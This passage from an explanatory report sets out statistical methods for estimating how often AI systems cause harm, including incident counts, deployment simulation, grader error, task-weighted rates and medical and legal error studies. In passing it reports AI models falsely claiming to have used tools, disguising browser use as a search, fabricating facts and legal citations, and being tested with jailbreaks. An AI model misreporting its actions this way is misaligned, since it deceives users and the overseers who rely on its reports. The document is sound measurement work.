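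The factors of two and 1.5 are rough guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. If the harm totals were uncertain by a factor of three, "mitigating" would get about 39% and "unclassifiable" about 49%. The paper's rule of thumb is that a change should be at least as large as the uncertainty around it. Here the rate fell by a factor of 1.8, but the harm totals are uncertain by a factor of two, so the classification is borderline even if the tests are sound.

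### Correcting for late reports

Reports of incidents from recent months are still reaching the databases, which makes those months look safer than they were. The software that Mengesha and colleagues use to search databases can allow three months for late reports to arrive. That may be too short, since *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* puts the average delay for self-driving incidents at 170 days. Some incidents take much longer to appear. In mid-2026, the AI Incident Database added an entry about Google's earthquake alerts in February 2023.

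The paper borrows a correction from public health called nowcasting. Analysts learn from past incidents how quickly reports arrive, then scale up the recent counts. Suppose delays follow an exponential distribution, a standard model for waiting times, with an average of 170 days. The share of reports that arrive within 90 days is then

1 − e^(−90/170) ≈ 41%.

If a database holds 20 incidents that happened 90 days ago, the corrected estimate is 20 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 49. This assumes that reports keep arriving at their old pace, which isn't true when an editor searches through years of Kosovan news. The correction also doesn't count harms that nobody ever reports.

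The model next adjusts for exposure and, where needed, for media attention. For self-driving cars, exposure is miles driven in California. For deepfakes, it is the number of stars (a kind of bookmark) that users of the code-sharing site GitHub have given to eight popular deepfake programs, with older stars counting for less. This measures programmers' interest better than it measures the number of deepfakes. The adjustment for media attention uses Google searches for "deepfake", but people may search for the word because someone has just targeted them with one. In that case, the adjustment removes some real harm from the estimate along with the effect of publicity.

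The output is one of six phases, ranging from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control. The self-driving data were sparse, with 75 incidents in 128 months and none in 57% of those months. After a comparison with California's compulsory collision reports, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* concludes that a model like this can't determine the phase by itself. It recommends that a panel of experts decide, using the model as one source among several.

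### When a count is only a lower bound, and when to abstain

A count of press reports is a lower bound on harm if each entry is a separate event that fits the definition. It can support a claim such as "at least three people were hurt", but not a rate, a trend or a ranking of companies. Raw database totals may not be lower bounds for a narrow question. The OECD monitor, for example, had 77 matches for three cases. Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many harms go unreported that even a database with some double counting probably undercounts them. That is plausible for AI harm as a whole, but a count of one kind of harm needs the duplicates removed first.

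The paper's database software does not report a trend when either period has fewer than three full matches. The AI Incident Database had only two self-harm matches for 2024, so under that rule no self-harm trend should be reported from it. The paper still mentions the rise as consistent with its main estimate, which gives the rise more weight than it deserves.

Giving no estimate is also right when the available figures are too far apart to combine. Civil-liberties campaigners have documented only a couple of wrongful arrests a year from mistaken facial recognition in the US. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 facial-recognition searches over roughly five years, and nobody has a full count for state and local police, who run most searches. The true number of wrongful arrests could be almost anywhere between the documented cases and the total number of searches.

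Deliberate attacks are even harder to count, because attackers don't report failed attempts. For AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, the best source shows that data breaches fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably has more to do with which organisations supplied data than with fewer attacks. Mengesha and colleagues also had no usable figure for attempted attacks, so they leave the question unclassified. They suggest that the authorities that receive breach reports from financial firms might be able to answer it.

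### Designing a reporting system that analysts can use

Better reporting would reduce the need to abstain. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked at nine US industries, including aviation, medicines, dams and nuclear power. They identify seven choices that anyone setting up a reporting system has to make:

- whether its purpose is to learn from mistakes or to hold someone responsible
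- who sends reports, and who receives them
- whether it covers safety, rights or security
- whether it accepts hazards and near misses as well as actual harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who gets to know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report

The choice of purpose affects most of the others. People are unlikely to volunteer a mistake they might be fined for, so few systems achieve both learning and accountability. Wei and Heim suggest that pursuing both may require separate systems. The threat of fines also makes incident rates harder to interpret. If voluntary reports of chatbot harm fell after a regulator introduced fines, the chatbots might have become safer, or their makers might have become less willing to report harm.

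A count of incidents is much more useful when analysts know what share of incidents get reported. US aviation has separate voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers and others. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife get reported. An analyst can divide the number of reported collisions by 0.91 to get a good estimate of the total, but no one has a comparable figure for chatbots.

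Capture-recapture, a method epidemiologists borrowed from wildlife biologists, can estimate the total number of incidents from overlapping lists. Suppose hospitals record 50 injuries from chatbot advice, the company that makes the chatbot records 40, and 10 appear on both lists. The company has recorded 10 of the hospitals' 50 cases, or a fifth. If it has recorded a fifth of all cases, the total is 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200, although the two lists contain only 80 different cases.

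Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists works only if being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on many of the same news stories, so they would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. Reports from hospitals, companies and users would be more independent. US pesticide monitoring already draws on a similar range of sources, including farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and medical laboratories.

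## Estimating how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use

Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate how often chatbots fail from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations. A developer can make a better estimate because it also has the ordinary conversations.

### Hard prompts and ordinary ones

OpenAI builds its "challenging prompts" test from real conversations in which earlier models gave bad replies. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content in 15.9% of these conversations but in 0.038% of replies in ordinary use, about 400 times less often. Both figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers.

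OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, warns that the error rates on its hard prompts don't represent average use. Similarly, an exam made up only of questions that last year's class got wrong would show which of this year's pupils are best at those questions, but not how many mistakes they make in an ordinary week's homework.

Even the rankings need some care, because a test built from earlier models' failures puts those models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that two earlier models did worse than Astra on a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to help with something it should refuse). It says their low scores were expected, since OpenAI had generated the attacks to beat earlier models.

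A hard-prompt test can also stop producing failures while models still fail in ordinary use. Four GPT-5 models in a row had a failure rate of 0.0% on the extremism prompts, but the rate of extremist content in ordinary use rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

### Multiplying by how common the request is

Outsiders often have nothing but a benchmark score. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. They suggest adjusting those rates for how often people make each kind of request:

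estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm prompts and 95.1% of its hateful ones. For the share of real requests they use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, where about 5 requests in 10,000 concern self-harm and 14 in 10,000 are hateful or toxic. This gives:

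- self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 1.1 per 100,000 requests
- hate: 0.049 × 0.0014 ≈ 6.9 per 100,000 requests

The model failed about twice as often on hate as on self-harm, but the estimated frequency is six times as high. (The paper's results for violence and sexual content don't follow from the shares printed beside them. They do if the two shares change places, so anyone reusing the table should check which is which.)

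This correction counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a failure, although the best reply to someone who self-harms is often long and helpful. It relies on a mix of requests from 2023 and 2024. It also misses misbehaviour that isn't tied to a particular kind of request, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The biggest assumption is that the model fails as often on ordinary requests as on the benchmark's prompts. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. If the assumption held for its hard prompts, dividing a model's real failure rate by its test failure rate would give the share of requests that seek such content, and that share should be about the same for every model. For hate, the result is 0.10% for GPT-5, 0.24% for GPT-5.1, 0.85% for GPT-5.2 and 0.68% for GPT-5.4. Requests for hateful content are unlikely to have become more than eight times as common within a few months,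 so the assumption is probably wrong for these prompts. A benchmark with more typical prompts might do better, but a corrected score is still a rough guess.

Yu and colleagues also extend the multiplication to estimate the annual cost of copyright lawsuits. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of a benchmark's copyright prompts. They assume that a medium-sized service receives 3.6 million requests a year, that 1% of these are of the relevant kind, that 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit, and that each lawsuit costs about $31,600. That comes to 216 failures, 0.43 lawsuits and about $13,600 a year. They offer this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and an error in any of the five numbers would change it proportionally.

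Totals like these also depend on how many people use a model. In the paper's test of how models respond to American teenagers who have attempted suicide, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was still 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

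A developer that can sample real requests doesn't need to guess how common they are. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replays past real conversations with a new model to forecast its behaviour rates before release. It has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message.
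2. It throws away the old model's reply and everything after it, and the new model writes a reply instead.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. OpenAI fixes the instructions for a grader, a language model that decides whether a reply shows a particular misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader marks a sample of the new model's real replies, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

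Suppose someone asked the old model about a tax form and then told it to check a figure online. The new model gets the same conversation, up to and including that request. If it claims to have looked up the figure when it hasn't, the grader counts one case of lying about tools. Forecasts are rates per reply. For example, OpenAI expected 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol to break its rules on harassment.

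Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours, which included producing forbidden content and forms of dishonesty such as inventing facts. The conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and "temporary chats", which some people may choose for their most sensitive questions. One advantage of real conversations is that models rarely classify them as tests. OpenAI has also simulated coding agents, which requires another model to imitate the tools.

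### How close the forecasts came

The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from almost exact to badly wrong. These are some of them, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
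|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser to do sums but presents this as a search. The forecast for it was 21 times too low, and Williams and colleagues admit that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

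Forecasting whether a behaviour will become more or less common is easier than forecasting its rate. The researchers compared simulation with the hard-prompt test on nine kinds of forbidden content. In 13 cases the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the hard-prompt test did so in seven (54%).

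That comparison is a little unfair to the hard-prompt test, because three of its six misses were on the extremism prompts, where it had no failures to compare. In the other ten cases, the hard-prompt test was right seven times and simulation nine times. On 14 smaller changes, the hard-prompt test was right nine times and simulation eight times, so neither was much better than chance.

It takes much less work to forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The researchers had registered a prediction that simulation would be more accurate than this for GPT-5.4, but overall it wasn't. Simulation was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed a lot, but nobody knows before release which ones those will be. Simulation still seems worth running, because OpenAI could not have learned from a forecast of no change that lying about tools was about to triple.

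Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. The researchers found this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the real rates but sometimes didn't. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. By July 2026, when OpenAI ran the same check on GPT-5.5, the median gap had fallen to a factor of 1.2.

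Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. OpenAI registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved its method after the model came out, and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective, and OpenAI later changed its method so much that it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts. It promises to do better, and it needs to, because checking forecasts after release is the method's main advantage over an ordinary test.

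### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors can't sample OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were correct about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

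In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that, for five OpenAI models, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An auditor could use such forecasts to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to decide whether a model meets a limit such as 10 per 100,000. Errors were about 37 times as large for agent-related behaviours, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. This isn't surprising, since two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% were only a greeting.

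Companies can't share their users' chats with one another, but public conversations make it possible to compare their models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a judge, itself an OpenAI model, found something wrong with their replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. The judge may have favoured other OpenAI models, although replacing it with a different OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking.

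### Below one in 200,000

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one case on average, and quite possibly none. By the rule of three, finding none would still be compatible with a rate as high as three in 200,000.

A rate of one in 200,000 still produces many cases on a service as large as ChatGPT. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* gives OpenAI's latest official figure as more than 2.5 billion messages a day.

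2,500,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 12,500

A behaviour just below the floor could therefore happen 12,500 times a day, or about 4.6 million times a year, and there could be several such behaviours. The true number may be higher, because OpenAI first gave the 2.5 billion figure in mid-2025 and ChatGPT has gained users since. It had 700 million weekly users that July, according to Panto, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported more than 1 billion active users a year later. If messages grew at the same rate as users, the daily number would rise from 12,500 to about 18,000.

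Misbehaviour that nobody has thought of has to be more common than misbehaviour people already look for before anyone finds it. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Allowing for chance, they could rule out only new kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a new kind could still occur about 71,000 times a day without being ruled out.

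Taking a larger random sample is a slow way to find rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages would happen 250 times a day, but a sample of a million would have only a 10% chance of including it. Oversampling risky conversations is more efficient. Suppose a filter that needs little compute picks out the 1% of messages that mention weapons, and all the failures of interest are in that 1%. Then 200,000 replies drawn from it would contain about as many failures as 20 million drawn from ordinary traffic, and the lowest rate the sample can detect would fall to one in 20 million. Oversampling doesn't make failures outside the 1% any easier to find.

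Small differences in wording make rare failures even harder to estimate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 versions of harmful requests without changing their meaning. The chance of a harmful reply sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. A developer worried about rare, severe failures therefore still needs people and programs to search for them deliberately, even though this can't measure how often they occur.

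### When most flags are wrong

All of these rates depend on a grader, and even a very good grader struggles with rare events. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful. The grader catches 90% of harmful replies (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). In a million replies:

- 100 are harmful, and the grader flags 90 of them
- 999,900 are harmless, and the grader flags about 1,000 of them
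- the share of flags that are right is 90 ÷ 1,090 ≈ 8%

This grader is right about 99.9% of replies, but 92% of its flags are wrong because the event it looks for is so rare. Ignoring that rarity when interpreting a flag is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson described the problem for software that detects network intruders, and *Beyond AUROC* (2026) cites that work in its study of jailbreak detectors.

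Anyone who took the share of flagged replies as the behaviour rate would report 0.109% instead of 0.01%, almost 11 times too much. There is a standard correction:

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here the formula gives (0.00109 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0001, which is correct. But the analyst has to know the false-positive rate very precisely. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.11% of harmless replies and the analyst believed it was 0.10%, the estimate would be 2.1 in 10,000, more than double the true rate.

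OpenAI's graders must have a far lower false-positive rate than this imaginary one. The self-harm grader flagged only 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so its false-positive rate can hardly be above 0.004%. Even so, nearly all of those flags could be correct, or very few, and OpenAI concedes that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. Checking the forecast after release can't show how many flags are correct, because the same grader labels the replies from before and after release. If half its flags were wrong both times, the forecast could look perfect even though both rates were twice as high as they should be.

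People can check the grader by reading a random sample of the flagged replies. Reading 200 would be enough to show that only about 8% of the flags were right. Finding harmful replies that the grader missed takes much more work. The example has ten among some 999,000 unflagged replies, so a reader would have to go through about 100,000 to find one. A second grader could recheck the flags, and if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, 81 real cases and one false alarm would remain. But language models often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

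### The people on the other end

A deployment simulation can't measure how often a model harms people, because nobody receives its replies. The replies that OpenAI samples after release did go to real people, but the grader evaluates only what the model wrote. The measured rate of unsafe answers about self-harm would be the same whether they went to novelists researching a scene or to people in danger. The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol also describe what the model itself produces, and separate safeguards may stop some of it from reaching the user.

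Users also change what they ask when the model changes, while a simulation holds their messages fixed. This made fairly little difference for GPT-5.4, but that model was a modest step up from GPT-5.2, and Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same after a big change in capabilities. Behaviour rates also change when the model stays the same. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although OpenAI's adjustments during that time may explain some of this.

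Suppose 2% of messages ask for medical advice, and the old model gets 2 in 1,000 of those dangerously wrong. That is 4 dangerous replies per 100,000 messages. The new model gets only 1 in 1,000 dangerously wrong, so replaying the old conversations with it gives a forecast of 2 per 100,000. But if people notice the improvement and medical questions rise to 6% of messages, the real rate will be 6 per 100,000. The new model would then give dangerous medical advice more often than the old one, even though it is half as likely to do so on any given medical question.

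## Splitting general use into tasks with their own error rates

Stratification means splitting use into tasks or groups of users and calculating a separate rate for each, as Waymo's human benchmark does for cities. It can show whether dangerous answers became more common because the model got worse or because people asked it riskier questions, which a single overall rate can't show.

For a general-purpose AI there are four steps:

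1. Find out what people use the system for, and how much.
2. Decide what counts as a failure at each task.
3. Measure how often the system fails at each task.
4. Multiply each failure rate by the amount of use and by how bad a failure is, then add up the results.

As a formula:

total harm = Σ (uᵢ × fᵢ × sᵢ)

The Σ means "add this up over all tasks", and i stands for one task. The use, uᵢ, is the number of times people use the system for that task. If uᵢ is instead the task's share of all uses, the formula gives the average harm per use. The failure rate, fᵢ, is the share of uses for that task in which the system fails. The severity, sᵢ, is the average harm per failure, including failures that hurt nobody.

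Severity is usually the hardest of the three to estimate. In the invented painkiller example, a million questions led to 2,000 wrong doses and five hospital stays, and each stay took away about 0.012 healthy years. The severity of a wrong dose is therefore 5 × 0.012 ÷ 2,000 = 0.00003 healthy years, or about 16 minutes. The chatbot's replies alone are not enough to calculate this figure.

### A better model with a higher total

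Suppose people use a chatbot for only two tasks, rewriting emails (task A) and getting medical advice (task B). All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Task A | Task B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model: share of use | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Old model: error rate | 0.1% | 2% | |
| Old model: share × error rate | 0.095% | 0.1% | **0.195%** |
| New model: share of use | 80% | 20% | 100% |
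| New model: error rate | 0.08% | 1.6% | |
| New model: share × error rate | 0.064% | 0.32% | **0.384%** |

The new model makes 20% fewer errors on each task, but the overall error rate nearly doubles because task B has grown from 5% to 20% of use.

Applying the new error rates to the old mix of use gives 0.95 × 0.08% + 0.05 × 1.6% = 0.156%, which is a fifth lower than before. Epidemiologists call this direct standardisation and use it to compare death rates between countries with older and younger populations. The 0.156% is the better guide to whether the model improved, while the 0.384% is more relevant to an insurer that pays for its errors. A developer could honestly publish either, so readers need to check which mix of use a rate assumes. Whether the extra errors leave anyone worse off depends on what those people would have done without the chatbot.

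The totals in the table treat every error as equally bad. If an error at task B is ten times as bad as one at task A, the total harm per hundred uses roughly triples instead of doubling, rising from 1.095 to 3.264 (where one error at task A counts as 1).

Splitting use into tasks also helps an analyst decide which replies to check. A random sample of 10,000 replies from the old model would include 500 from task B, with about ten errors. Checking 5,000 replies from each task would find about 100 errors on task B and five on task A. If errors on task B are ten times as bad, the equal split reduces the typical error in the estimated total harm from about 29% to 10%. If all errors are equally bad, it makes almost no difference, because the estimate for task B gets better but the one for task A gets worse.

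### Where the weights come from

The best public figures on how people use chatbots come from the companies that run them. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. According to the documentation for its first version, OpenAI samples 100,000 messages a month from adults' personal accounts, and a language model assigns each message one topic.

Practical advice was the largest topic in the October 2026 release, at 28.1% of requests (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Coding help was down to 4.6%. Looking things up made up about one message in five (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). An analyst still using the July 2024 weights would overweight writing by almost 60%.

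These categories suit economists better than safety analysts. "Practical guidance" combines health questions with tutoring, how-to advice and brainstorming. "Self-expression" groups someone's thoughts about a divorce with greetings and role-playing games. OpenAI's classifier uses 24 finer labels, including one for health, fitness, beauty and self-care but none for legal questions. However, the files described in that documentation contain only seven broad topics.

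OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) introduces more detailed data on work use, covering 165 activities in nearly 100 countries. Rijo (2026) reports in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* that decisions make up 21.6% of work use in the US, but these could be as minor as choosing a font or as serious as closing a factory.

The frequency of rare tasks is hard to estimate even with 100,000 messages. A task that accounts for one message in 10,000 would appear about ten times in a month's sample, and a count of ten is compatible with a long-run average from 4.8 to 18.4 per sample. OpenAI also adds random noise to protect users' privacy, which distorts small categories the most. The data exclude business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

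Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations with its Claude models by what they produce. In its June report, the most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). The mix of uses changes quickly. Personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more medical questions and seek more emotional support. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Someone who used a week in May to estimate harm in April would give tax mistakes far too little weight.

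The two companies' percentages aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations. The median Claude conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, so it counts once in Anthropic's figures but would count about 13 times in OpenAI's. Weights should use the same unit as the failure rates they are applied to, whether that is messages or conversations.

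### Harmful medical advice

Medicine has some of the most careful measurements of failure at a single task. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) chose 100 real cases in ten specialties from questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists. They changed details to hide the patients' identities, and made ten variants of each case that shouldn't change the right advice.

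To define failure, they listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three doctors rated each one from 1 to 9, where 1 means that doing it could cause severe harm and 9 means that leaving it out could. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors agree.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a dangerous reaction to an immunotherapy drug but wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead more slowly, with other drugs to dampen the reaction.

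Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Recommending nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so counting only harmful recommendations as failures would have missed most of them. However, the automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the reply only implied it, and many of the omissions involved counselling or follow-up.

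These percentages would be misleading in the formula as the failure rate for health questions on ChatGPT, because they come from cases that puzzled a doctor enough to consult a specialist, and most people's questions are simpler. Wu and colleagues warn that the percentages aren't rates of real clinical events. They chose severity weights of 1 for a mild error, 8 for a moderate one and 24 for a severe one because these gave a stable ranking of models. They have no evidence that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one.

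*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) is closer to ordinary use, though its models are now old. Doctors evaluated four chatbots' answers to 222 questions of the kind patients ask about primary care. They found 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13% for GPT-4o and for Meta's Llama. They also used a broader category, "problematic", so Llama's failure rate on the same questions is either 13% or 43.2%, depending on the definition.

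### False legal citations

Failure should be easier to define in law, because a court case that a chatbot cites either exists or doesn't. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 citations in legal databases. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or if its name didn't match its reference number.

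About 25% of the early GPT-3.5 models' citations were false. The figure fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These rates are lower bounds on all citation errors, since Liu and colleagues didn't count real cases cited for claims they don't support. They may still overestimate errors in ordinary legal work, because the requests imitated court filings in which AI had already invented citations. OpenAI's hard prompts have the same bias.

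The rate also depends on whether the unit is a citation or a document. If each model answered each request once, the average document had about 11 citations. Assuming that errors are independent, the chance of at least one false citation in such a document is

1 − (1 − 0.0123)¹¹ ≈ 13% for GPT-4o, and
1 − (1 − 0.0657)¹¹ ≈ 53% for GPT-5.1.

False citations probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower both figures. But newer models cite more cases per document, which raises the figure. The rate per document matters more to a judge who has to throw out a filing because of one invented case.

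Even checking whether a cited case exists can be unreliable. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checks citations by four systems against two versions of a national registry of court decisions, built ten weeks apart. In the same text, 15% to 21% of the citations seemed to be false against the earlier version, but only 0.1% to 1.1% against the later one. The ranking of the four systems also changed. A real case that is missing from the registry looks the same as an invented one, so anyone who publishes such a rate should first run a sample of known real citations through the same check.

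Other figures for legal errors differ even more. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites earlier research in which commercial legal research tools made things up on 17% to 33% of queries, and general-purpose models on at least 58%. These are rates per query, so they can't be ranked against the 6.57%. The paper also mentions a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Like other incident counts, this one can't be converted to a rate without a measure of exposure, which here is the number of filings people write with AI.

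### Fixing the task in advance

Utah has made errors much easier to count by limiting what an AI system may do. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments to new patients. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months and relaxes certain rules only for the services in Nolla's proposal. Adding another service requires a written amendment signed by all parties. Nolla must report to the state, and outside auditors can receive data without patients' names. Nolla's terms of service can't exclude liability for medical harm caused by the AI's output. This may also make injuries easier to count, because patients have more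 reason to report an injury if they can claim compensation for it.

These limits provide most of what is needed to calculate a harm rate. There is one task, the unit of exposure is a patient, and an error is a decision that a doctor wouldn't have made. To catch errors, doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3% if they found no errors in the first 100 patients, and 0.6% if they found none in 500.

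The doctors' reviews still measure decisions, not what happens to patients' skin. A doctor who sees the AI's choice first may also agree with it too readily. A stronger design would have some doctors choose a treatment without seeing the AI's choice, then compare their choices with the AI's.

Utah's earlier pilot with another company, Doctronic, also has a fixed list of drugs. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company's AI renews prescriptions for 191 common ones, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The list includes psychiatric drugs and birth control, so an error could be more serious than prescribing the wrong acne cream, but it is just as easy to count.

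Someone could ask a general chatbot about acne too. It might recommend a cream, a change of diet or a friend's leftover antibiotics, or reassure the person about a spot that is really skin cancer. An analyst would have to decide which of these replies were failures before counting any. The drawback of Utah's approach is that a good record with acne creams would provide no evidence about anything else people ask a chatbot.

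### Uses that don't fit the list

Conversations often cover more than one task. Someone might ask for help with a letter to a landlord, then ask whether the eviction is legal, and then admit to not having slept for a week. If the analyst labels the whole conversation "writing", any harm from the legal advice will raise the failure rate for writing. Labelling each message separately helps, but some harms build up over many messages and can't be assigned to any one of them.

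The severity of a failure also depends on who is asking. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) examined more than 800,000 work messages to ChatGPT and found that 16.8% concerned tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the user's. A lawyer would probably notice an invented case, but a salesperson drafting a contract might not. An analyst could split each task by the user's expertise, but each group would then contain fewer failures. Dividing 200 failures among OpenAI's 165 work activities already leaves an average of just over one per activity, far too few to estimate a rate.

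People also branch out into new uses, which makes old failure rates less useful even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia requests rose to 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image tool in April 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people double the number of distinct tasks they have tried within six months of signing up. Anthropic (2026) noted in March that the ten most common tasks made up a smaller share of Claude conversations than in November 2025.

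Any list of tasks also leaves out some conversations. OpenAI has a category for "other" and unclear messages, and Anthropic's classifier found no output in 7% of conversations. The conversations left out could contain some of the worst harms, because strange or deliberately disguised requests are hard to classify. Suppose 93% of conversations fit the list, and a chatbot fails in 0.1% of them. Its overall failure rate is 0.1% if it fails equally often in the other 7%, but 0.443% if it fails in 5% of them. In the second case, 79% of all failures are in conversations that don't fit the list.

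Leaving the remainder out of the sum is the same as assuming it contains no failures. It is better to read a random sample of it. If an analyst read 300 of these conversations and found no failures, the rule of three would put the remainder's failure rate below 1% and the total below about 0.16%.

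## Choosing what to compare the AI with

Whether an AI leaves people better or worse off depends on what they would have done without it, which an error rate alone doesn't show. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 100 answers about medicines. Its users are worse off if they would otherwise have asked a pharmacist who makes fewer such mistakes, but better off if they would have asked a friend who gives dangerous advice one time in ten. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers, but people who ask a chatbot for help have many alternatives, so whoever chooses the baseline has a lot of influence over the conclusion.

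### Six baselines

| Baseline | What the comparison can show | Data needed | How the choice can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
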